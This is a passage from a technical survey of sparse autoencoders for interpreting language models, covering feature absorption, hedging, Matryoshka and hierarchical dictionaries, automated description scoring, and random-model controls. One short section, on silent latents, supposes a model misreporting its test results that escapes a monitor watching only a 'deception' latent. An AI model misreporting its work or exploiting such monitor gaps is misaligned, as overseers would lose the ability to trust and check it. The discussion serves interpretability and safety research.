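One latent in layer 3 seemed to respond to words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Another latent responded to "short" in its various spellings. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as the first latent usually was, so it added about as much of the S direction as the first latent usually did.

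Chanin and colleagues then tested whether Gemma used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than removing any other latent. Removing only the part of the latent outside the S direction had no significant effect. Gemma therefore used the S direction even though the "starts with S" latent was inactive.

To measure how common this was, they took the words that a probe classified correctly and counted those that met two conditions:

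- Every main latent for the letter was silent.
- One other latent had a clearly larger effect on the model's answer than the rest, and its direction had at least a small component along the probe's.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. The measurement also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that layer attention has already moved the information about a word's first letter to the position where the model answers, and changing the word's own activation has little effect.

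*SAEBench* (2025) changed the test to measure how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction instead of how much it affects the answer. The test can now be used at any layer, but it no longer provides evidence that the model uses the contribution. Using this version, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, measured an absorption rate of 49% for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

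Spelling may be an unusually bad case, because every word implies its first letter and common words often have their own latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

### Hedging

Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that narrow dictionaries have the opposite fault. If the autoencoder has no latent to spare for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latent of a correlated feature.

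Suppose the dictionary in the animal example has only one latent. If the latent points along *p*, it reconstructs animals other than dogs perfectly but misses *c* on every dog, for an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting it 32 degrees towards *c* lowers the average error to 0.19, so a mixed direction does better, as it does when L0 is too low. A stronger L1 penalty would not prevent this mixing, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as the untilted one.

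| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Latents available | one for each feature | too few |
| Relation between features | one implies the other, at least usually | any correlation |
| Effect on the general latent | silent on some inputs that have the feature | direction includes part of another feature |
| Worse in | wider dictionaries | narrower dictionaries |

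Their experiments with one latent and two features gave the expected results. When the second feature implied the first, the latent included some of the second. When the features tended not to occur together, it included a negative amount of the second. When the features were only loosely correlated, a strong L1 penalty could prevent the mixing, because a mixed latent would also be active when the second feature occurred alone. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the autoencoder's learned centre was slightly wrong because it included the second feature at its average strength.

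One experiment measured hedging in a language model by training an autoencoder, adding 64 latents, and continuing to train it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents contained parts of features that now had their own latents, further training should remove those parts. The measure of hedging was therefore how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones, minus the shift along random directions.

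On Gemma-2-2B, the shift was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that appears in such links and elsewhere.

The steep rise in narrow dictionaries is good evidence of hedging. The small effect that remains in wide dictionaries is weaker evidence, because random directions are a poor baseline. Learned directions lie where the activations vary most, and ordinary drift during training may also favour those directions.

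### What a silent latent means

A latent can be inactive even when its concept is present, because another latent's direction may include that concept, as the direction for "short" included the letter S. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about splitting and absorption.

This weakens safety arguments that rely on a list of features. If a latent activates on many examples of deception but not when a model misreports its test results, because that behaviour has its own latent, someone who monitors only the deception latent would miss the misreporting. Checking the inputs that activate the deception latent most strongly would not reveal the gap, because all of them would be deceptive.

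Absorption may also make edits unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter Gemma reported by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's. The edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but they did not show that it was the cause.

The general latent's decoder direction can be correct even when its encoder misses cases, so the reconstruction's dot product with that direction can help detect the missed cases. In the animal example, the reconstruction of a dog has a dot product of 1 with *p* even though the "animal" latent does not activate. But in a layer that represents many features, unrelated features also have non-zero dot products with *p*, so a small value would be weak evidence that the general feature is present.

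### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs its input several times, using a larger part of its dictionary each time. Bussmann and colleagues used the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions, so the early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones.

In the animal example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "animal" latent. On a dog, this dictionary's squared error is 1 if the latent is active and 2 if it is inactive, so leaving it inactive is now penalized even if a later latent could represent the whole dog.

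Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial features arranged in a tree. The ordinary autoencoder's parent latents were inactive when a child was active, but the Matryoshka autoencoder's parent latents stayed active. They then studied a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". The matching latent in a dictionary of 1,000 did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent still responded to the name.

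The results on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The drop in absorption is large for such a small loss in reconstruction. But on models trained to play board games, where researchers know which features to look for, Matryoshka autoencoders showed no clear advantage and did somewhat worse at a high L0. Their results on the synthetic benchmarks were mixed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that different runs or sparsity levels use the same features.

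Nesting also causes hedging, because the smallest dictionary is a narrow autoencoder. In the animal example, that dictionary's only latent would lower the error by tilting towards *c*. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so the right weights can make the two effects roughly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly.

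On Gemma-2-2B, the best compromise gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. An autoencoder with these weights beat the ordinary and standard Matryoshka autoencoders on several measures and still had little absorption. Results on one test, which removes a misleading association from a classifier, were better with higher weights on the small dictionaries, and the researchers could not explain why. They also showed that one set of weights can't always balance the two faults for every feature.

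### Masking words during training

Another approach is to change the data in the hope of breaking up accidental associations between features. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced a random 30% of tokens with "..." before running the text through the language model, then trained the autoencoder on the resulting activations.

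They added masking to Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents. The table shows their absorption scores, where higher means less absorption:

| Model and L0 | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Pythia-160M, 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most when codes were very sparse, but it slightly increased absorption on Gemma at the two highest L0 values. On Pythia at an L0 of 20, it reduced the variance explained from 72.2% to 71.3%. Classifiers that used the latents did better on unfamiliar data with masking, but not as well as probes on the raw activations. Since the tables give one score per setting, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

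Allowing more active latents had a much larger effect than masking. On Pythia, raising L0 from 20 to 160 increased the score by 11 points without masking. This fits the earlier evidence that many autoencoders are too sparse, although a higher L0 can also make latents activate on the wrong inputs.

Masking can separate words that often appear near each other, but it probably can't remove the main cause of absorption, which is that some features always imply others. For example, "short" starts with S in every context, and every dog is an animal.

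### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

Some designs prevent a specific latent from being active without its more general parent. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), each general latent has its own small autoencoder for specific cases, which runs only when the general latent is active, so the "corgi" latent can be active only if the "dog" latent is. This rules out the wrong dictionary in the animal example, because silencing "animal" would also silence "dog".

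It is difficult to decide which latents belong together. Researchers often call one latent the parent of another if it is active on nearly all the inputs where the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test identifies false parents. One latent was active on a fifth of all tokens and had no clear meaning, but it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. Another responded to time words such as "today" and "morning" but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties counted as its child.

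They therefore also require both latents' directions to align with the child concept's direction, which they estimate with a probe. Their autoencoder assigns each latent a parent, lets it activate only when that parent is active, and reconstructs the input at several levels, as Matryoshka autoencoders do. During training, it moves dead latents to new parents. It found more coherent families than other designs did, partly because the coherence test matches what it optimises, and had about as little absorption as Matryoshka autoencoders.

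A tree gives each latent only one parent, but the word "short" both starts with S and is an adjective. Gating the latent for "short" by one of these features would not stop it from absorbing the other. Bussmann and colleagues drew their latents as a tree and kept only the closest parent for each, although some had several plausible parents.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does not fix the hierarchy in advance and uses matching pursuit as the encoder. Cao and colleagues credit matching pursuit with partly reducing absorption, but it was also the encoder that fitted noise on the large synthetic benchmark.

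### What reconstruction cannot decide

Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, without further assumptions, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together. The ambiguity remains for a parent feature and its child, even though the parent also occurs alone. The animal example assumed that the network has one feature for animals and another for what is specific to dogs. But a network with one feature for dogs and another for all other animals could produce exactly the same activation vectors. For that network, the dictionary with *p* and (*p* + *c*)/√2 would be correct, and the "animal" latent would be inactive on dogs because it represents "other animals".

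Sparsity favours the second description and nesting favours the first, but both descriptions fit the activations equally well. Choosing between them requires evidence about how the network uses the directions. The experiment on "short" provided such evidence, because Gemma's answer depended on the S direction even when the latent for S was inactive.

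## Results on language models and the controls that test them

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with a dictionary, so researchers ask whether people can describe what activates a latent, and whether changing the latent affects the model's output in a way that fits the description. Before 2023, the evidence was a few selected examples from BERT and unclear results from Conjecture's small transformer. Two papers from 2023 gave the first convincing evidence on both questions. Experiments with random networks and random dictionaries have since shown that latents with a clear description are surprisingly easy to get.

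### Scoring descriptions automatically

A dictionary with thousands of latents is too large to read by hand. OpenAI researchers had published an automated way of describing neurons, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to latents. It has four steps:

1. Run the language model on 50,000 pieces of text, each 64 tokens long, and record the latent's activation on every token as a whole number from 0 to 10.
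2. Take the 20 pieces with the strongest activations, show five of them to GPT-4, and ask for a short description of what activates the latent.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 along with ten new pieces of text, five that activate the latent strongly and five chosen at random. GPT-3.5 predicts the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the latent's score.

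A score of 1 means the description predicts the activations perfectly, and 0 means it is useless. The first five latents in one dictionary, in arbitrary order, averaged 0.31. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

The score depends heavily on the test text. Most latents are inactive on most tokens, so a small random sample may contain no strong activations. Adding text that strongly activates the latent solves this, but it makes the test easier, because GPT-3.5 mostly has to distinguish strong activations from none. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random text, the scores fell considerably.

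A latent can also score highly without pointing in the direction of a feature, just as the "green or blue" probe in the three-colour example was accurate even though no feature had its direction.

### Two small Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Their autoencoders used a ReLU, an L1 penalty, and the same weights for encoding and decoding. Each took less than an hour to train on a single GPU.

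They compared the latents with four other sets of directions: the individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, principal components, and the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA). ICA finds directions along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible. This makes sense when features are rare, because a rare feature gives many values near zero and a few large ones, while interference from many other features tends to look Gaussian.

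The comparison used 150 directions from each method at each layer, and dictionaries with two latents per dimension. In the early layers, the latents scored much higher than any alternative. ICA, the best alternative, had caught up by layer 4. In the last layer, the latents were barely better than the alternatives. The coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to describe than random directions, as expected if those coordinates are arbitrary.

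The decline may mean that autoencoders work less well in later layers, but the scoring method could also be responsible. Latents near the output may be best described by the tokens they make more likely, and GPT-4 saw only the text that activated them. For example, one latent in the last layer activated before closing brackets and made them more likely, so a description based on the current token would miss this effect.

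The method worked less well on MLP layers, where many latents died. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active often enough to score, so there were fewer live latents than neurons.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents could isolate a particular behaviour. In their task, Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to somebody, so the model should predict "Bob" as the next word. They ran the model on a version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the latents' activations. Then they ran it on the original sentence and set some latents at one layer to their saved values. For a latent with direction *d*, original activation *a* and saved activation *a*′, this added (*a*′ − *a*)*d* to the activation vector.

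If the chosen latents carry the name, the model's predictions should move towards those for the Vanessa sentence. An algorithm ranked the latents by how much each one moved the predictions in that direction, averaged over 50 examples. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, getting equally close to the target predictions took fewer latents than principal components and a smaller total change to the activation vectors.

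A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the improvement came from sparsity rather than from using an autoencoder. The sparsest dictionaries could not get as close to the target as others because they reconstructed the activations less accurately. This experiment is better evidence than the description scores because it tests what the model does with the directions. However, it covers only one simple task.

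### A model with one layer

Bricken and colleagues studied their one-layer transformer, which has 512 MLP neurons, in much more detail. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens and the autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents. In a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of these were never active and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million, which leaves 3,636 latents.

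A latent's effect on the output is easy to work out in a one-layer model. The MLP layer writes directly to the model's output, so a latent raises or lowers the score of each next token by an amount roughly proportional to its activation. Researchers can calculate these effects by multiplying the latent's direction by the model's later weights. The autoencoder's training doesn't use those weights, so the effects are an independent check on what it has learned.

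### The Arabic-script latent

One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script, which is used for Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues checked this with a simple detector that compares how likely a piece of text is to appear in Arabic script with how likely it is to appear in the training data overall. The detector relies on Arabic characters having their own ranges of character codes.

Tokens in Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent, about 620 times their share of the data. That percentage rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The weak activations on other text could mean that the latent's direction is slightly wrong, although they affect the output less than strong ones do.

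The latent also missed some Arabic text. It did not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another latent did. For Arabic characters that take up two tokens, it responded only to the second token, while a different latent responded to the first. Its activation still had a correlation of 0.74 with the detector over 40 million tokens.

The latent's effects on the model's output also matched its description. The tokens it promoted most were Arabic characters and parts of them. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model generated text that matched their interpretation of the latent.

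Researchers could not have found the Arabic-script latent by examining any single neuron. Its direction had sizeable components along at least 27 neurons. Among the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, Arabic script appeared only once, for one neuron. The neuron whose activation correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

Finally, they trained a second transformer on the same data but from different starting weights, then trained another dictionary on its activations. One latent in the new dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with the original Arabic latent. This match makes it unlikely that the original latent was an accident of one model. However, both models learned from the same text, so the match could come from the text as well as from how transformers represent it.

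Bricken and colleagues gave the same treatment to three other latents:

| Latent | Correlation with its detector | Correlation with its match in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 text | 0.38 | 0.85 |

A latent can have a low correlation with a detector because the detector is inaccurate. The base64 detector also picked up hexadecimal numbers, for which the dictionary had a separate latent. The DNA detector missed sequences with spaces between groups of letters, but the DNA latent activated on them.

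### The rest of the dictionary

Bricken and colleagues had chosen these four latents because a simple program could check them. To judge the rest, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. His scale went up to 14 and covered both what activated each one and what it promoted. He rated several ranges of activation separately, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning if one looks only at its strongest examples. The median rating was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, so he usually could not even guess what a neuron represented.

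Anthropic's model Claude 2 then wrote descriptions for a larger sample of latents and neurons and used them to predict activations on new text, with significantly better results for latents. It also used the descriptions to judge whether a latent or neuron should promote particular tokens. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The advantage in predicting activations depends partly on how the examples are weighted. Half of the test examples came from text that activated the latent. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the examples to match ordinary text, many latents' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Almost all the weight then fell on tokens where the latent was inactive, so even a few false positives could sharply lower a score. The reweighted test is harsh, but it shows that a description can explain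 well when a latent is active and still be too imprecise to pick out those cases in ordinary text.

Matches in the second model were common but less close than those for the four chosen latents. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Latents with matching activations did not always have matching calculated output effects. The activations of two latents for an abbreviation of the journal *PLOS ONE* correlated at 0.98, but their effects across the whole vocabulary correlated negatively. Both strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation in citations. Their effects on other tokens were small and apparently random, probably because of interference from other features.

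### Larger models

The 2023 results came from very small models. Bricken and colleagues thought the main obstacle to using larger ones was engineering. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters. Many features would also be rare, so the autoencoder might need a large share of the original training text, and could take more compute to train than the model itself.

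In 2024, laboratories showed that dictionary learning could run on much larger language models. Korznikov and colleagues list dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4 and openly available models such as Google's Gemma 2. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these. The GPT-4 dictionary had 16 million latents, almost 4,000 times as many as the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues. The work did not show whether the latents were the right ones, since larger models also have no list of true features to check them against.

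Laboratories have since differed in their enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and said it was giving the method lower priority. Researchers still widely use its Gemma Scope dictionaries, and Chanin treated them as the standard examples in his 2026 audit of the field's benchmarks. Several of Korznikov's co-authors had themselves used sparse autoencoders in 2025 to study how language models reason.

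### Random networks

Latents with a clear description might reflect the text rather than anything the model learned. One way to check is to train autoencoders on a network whose weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

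- the model's actual weights before training began;
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- new random weights everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input and output, which kept their trained values.

As a control that should fail, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

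They trained TopK autoencoders with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time, and sampled 100 latents from each. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe each latent. They then gave it text with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to classify whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. This takes less compute than predicting every activation and gives similar rankings.

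On the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more in the smaller models. Reconstruction measures were also much closer between the trained and random versions than between either and the noise control. Training on ten times as much data gave similar results in the two models tested.

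Bricken and colleagues had already found something similar when they shuffled the entries in each of their transformer's weight matrices and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Heap and colleagues say that automated scores separated the trained and random models well in that experiment, but Bricken and colleagues report a higher median score for the random model in their appendix. Many of the random model's latents responded to only one token, which made them very easy to describe. Among the other latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the random model's scored about as well as ordinary neurons.

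A random network can produce latents like these because it gives the same token a similar vector each time. In the three-colour example, suppose a layer with arbitrary weights doubles every first coordinate. Red moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0), green from (−0.5, 0.87) to (−1, 0.87), and blue from (−0.5, −0.87) to (−1, −0.87). If only one colour is active at a time, the points still lie on three rays, and an autoencoder can find one direction for each colour. Those directions are correct for the new activations, but they don't show that the layer has learned anything.

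Heap and colleagues found that random layers may even add sparse structure. They made artificial data from sparse features, in the same way as Conjecture, and Gaussian data without them. Autoencoders needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse-feature data as well as the Gaussian data. After both passed through a random two-layer network, this difference almost disappeared because the Gaussian data became much easier to reconstruct sparsely. A good sparse reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a network's inputs were made of sparse features.

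Despite these results, the latents of trained and random models differed in how closely they were tied to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is zero if one token accounts for all the activation and rises as more tokens share it. Entropy increased from layer to layer in trained models, but it was generally lower in random ones and did not increase in the same way. For example, one latent in layer 8 of the trained Pythia-6.9B had a description about economic development and business, while the strongest examples for one latent in a random version were "Starkville", the company "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which share only the token "Stark".

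Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a good score, meaning they responded to many different tokens in a pattern that their descriptions captured. Random models lacked such latents, and in those models, latents that responded to more tokens generally scored lower. Averaging scores over a whole dictionary hides this difference, because a latent for "Stark" can score as well as one for economic development.

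The strongest reply to the random-network result comes from the effects of latents on a model's output. Claude's guesses about which tokens a latent should promote had a median accuracy of 74% for the trained one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, but were no better than chance for the shuffled version. A random network's later weights don't use the directions, so a latent can have a clear description without a matching effect on the output. The Arabic latent did have a matching effect, and it also responded to many different tokens, unlike most latents with good descriptions in random networks.

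Heap and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suspect that language is different because its meaningful units, such as rare words, are already sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be. If they are right, features that a model has to compute should pass this control more easily than features close to individual words.

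### Random dictionaries

A trained model can also have a dictionary that is partly random. Korznikov and colleagues compared their fully trained autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that detect each latent keep their random starting values, but its threshold and its direction can be learned.
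- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

One autoencoder's reconstruction was already close to its final quality after 5% of training, while most of its directions were still near their starting points. The soft-frozen version therefore tests how much an autoencoder can achieve when its directions stay close to where they started.

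Besides reconstruction, they tested how well the latents could identify concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text. For each concept, they used labels to choose the best latent, or the best five, and trained a classifier on those alone. They also tested whether editing latents could change one fact without changing others. For example, they replaced some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. A mask trained on labelled examples determined which latents to replace. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

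The table gives averages over three random seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy with one latent | Accuracy with five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

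Descriptions of latents predicted their activations almost as well for the soft-frozen version as for the trained one. GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each version and used the descriptions to predict whether new pieces of text would activate them. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The frozen encoder did worse, but about 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7. A latent in one of the frozen versions responded to words for kindness and other good qualities in people.

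Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the usual measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and researchers can use labels to pick those out afterwards. The encoder may learn to choose well from a large random dictionary, though Korznikov and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed this.

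Their summary that the frozen versions "match" trained autoencoders is too strong, because no single version matched the trained one on every measure. The summary combines the frozen decoder's accuracy with one latent and the soft-frozen decoder's editing score. The truly frozen versions also reconstructed much less. The frozen decoder left 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the trained version. Across all models, layers and frozen versions, the trained autoencoder was significantly better on reconstruction in 30 of 30 comparisons, on accuracy with one latent in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons do not show that the versions were equal.

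The editing scores also differ more than they appear to. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact and would always leave the others unchanged. The frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is only slightly above that baseline, and its gain is about a quarter of the trained version's. On a layer of Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and identified concepts no better than chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Little can be learned about the dictionaries from the close scores on that layer, because even the trained one could barely edit anything.

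The soft-frozen version is harder to dismiss, since it worked as well as the trained one for editing facts. But it is less random than its name suggests. A unit-length direction can combine 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of a perpendicular feature direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity with the feature would then be 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would take a lot of learning. The encoder is also free to learn when the feature is present.

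Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction. An exact match is therefore very unlikely, but a partial match could still be good enough for the tests. They also tried stricter limits, including one that required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction. A direction could then still have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature. Accuracy with one latent fell to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681, so most of the performance remained.

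The soft-frozen result therefore shows that the tests depend little on exact directions. If the starting directions are unrelated to the features, the latents typically can't get closer than about 53 degrees to the features, yet the dictionary can pass the tests nearly as well as a trained one. Such a dictionary might be good enough for labeling latents or finding inputs that activate them, but not for finding the directions along which the model writes its features.

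Small differences in these scores may not mean much. Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope autoencoder five times with different random seeds. He found that two description scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the gap to be reliable, and two single runs of the one-latent classification test by at least 0.035. The description scores of the trained and soft-frozen versions differ by 0.02, just above the first threshold. These thresholds cover only the noise in scoring, and retraining each autoencoder would add more.

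Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They recommend training the three frozen versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure separately. They did not test the frozen versions on the name-completion experiment or on the tests that Bricken and colleagues used for the Arabic latent. Those would be harder for a random dictionary to pass, because a few latents must account for a specific behaviour, and no labels are used to pick them from thousands of candidates for each concept.

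## What the dictionary leaves out, and whether directions are the right unit

An autoencoder splits each activation vector into a reconstruction and an error, *h* = *ĥ* + *e*. The latents describe only *ĥ*, but the language model computes with all of *h*.

### The damage from dropping the error

To find out how much the error matters, researchers replace the activation vectors at one layer with their reconstructions, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much the model's next-token loss increases. They often report the result as a percentage of loss recovered, where 100% is the loss of the intact model and 0% is the loss when the layer's activations are deleted.

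This percentage can make the damage look small. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 12 with the activations deleted and 2.3 with the reconstructions. The autoencoder recovers 97% of the loss, but the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rises by 35%. In the Pythia-70m experiment described earlier, perplexity rose by 60%.

Recent papers more often give the share of variance explained. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) analysed only dictionaries that explained more than 85%. The fully trained Gemma-2-2B autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues explained about 85%. The missing 15% is still substantial, because its typical length is √0.15, or 39%, of an activation vector's typical distance from the average.

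Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the error also complicates experiments on single latents. If a researcher changes a code from *a* to *a*′ and gives the model the new reconstruction, the model also loses *e*, so the result combines the effects of the edit and the loss of *e*. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding *D*(*a*′ − *a*) to the original vector instead, which preserves *e*. Cunningham and colleagues did this in their experiment with "Bob" and "Vanessa". But this method also preserves any trace of the edited concept that the latents had missed.

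### Much of the error is predictable

A linear map can often predict part of an autoencoder's error from the activation vector, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) took about 247,000 activation vectors from each of several layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the vectors to the errors of public autoencoders and tested it on vectors they had held back. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and typically about half. A linear formula for the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that length for most autoencoders.

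Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose a layer has two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary has a latent only for the first. The error on the vector (*x*, *y*) is then (0, *y*), which is a linear function of the vector. A larger dictionary could include the missing direction and remove this error.

Shrinkage is not the main explanation. If the map were only restoring length lost to shrinkage, its predictions would point in almost the same direction as the activation vectors, but the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.5.

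The rest of the error, which the linear map could not predict, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each of the two parts of one dictionary's error. The autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were slightly harder to describe. Choosing better codes for the existing dictionary barely reduced the unpredictable part, so a weak encoder is probably not the cause.

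Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

These results make it less likely that training ever larger dictionaries will produce a complete list of features. Some of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, but at a fixed sparsity some of it apparently doesn't. A safety argument that relies on the absence of a feature would have to rule out that the feature is in this remaining error. The claim that this part will never shrink is an extrapolation from existing dictionaries, though. In some layers it fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, and allowing more active latents also reduced it.

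### Days of the week on a circle

Some lasting error may come from features that no single direction can represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday.

A circle takes up two dimensions, but so does any pair of ordinary features, so the definition in this work depends on whether the two dimensions can be separated. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of the first kind, and separate directions for different dog breeds an example of the second. The coordinates of a circle depend on each other, because a first coordinate near 1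 forces the second to be near 0, and rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence.

The researchers found the circles using sparse autoencoders. They grouped latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes that could not be split into separate features. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by this test. A dictionary can therefore contain a multi-dimensional feature that no single latent corresponds to.

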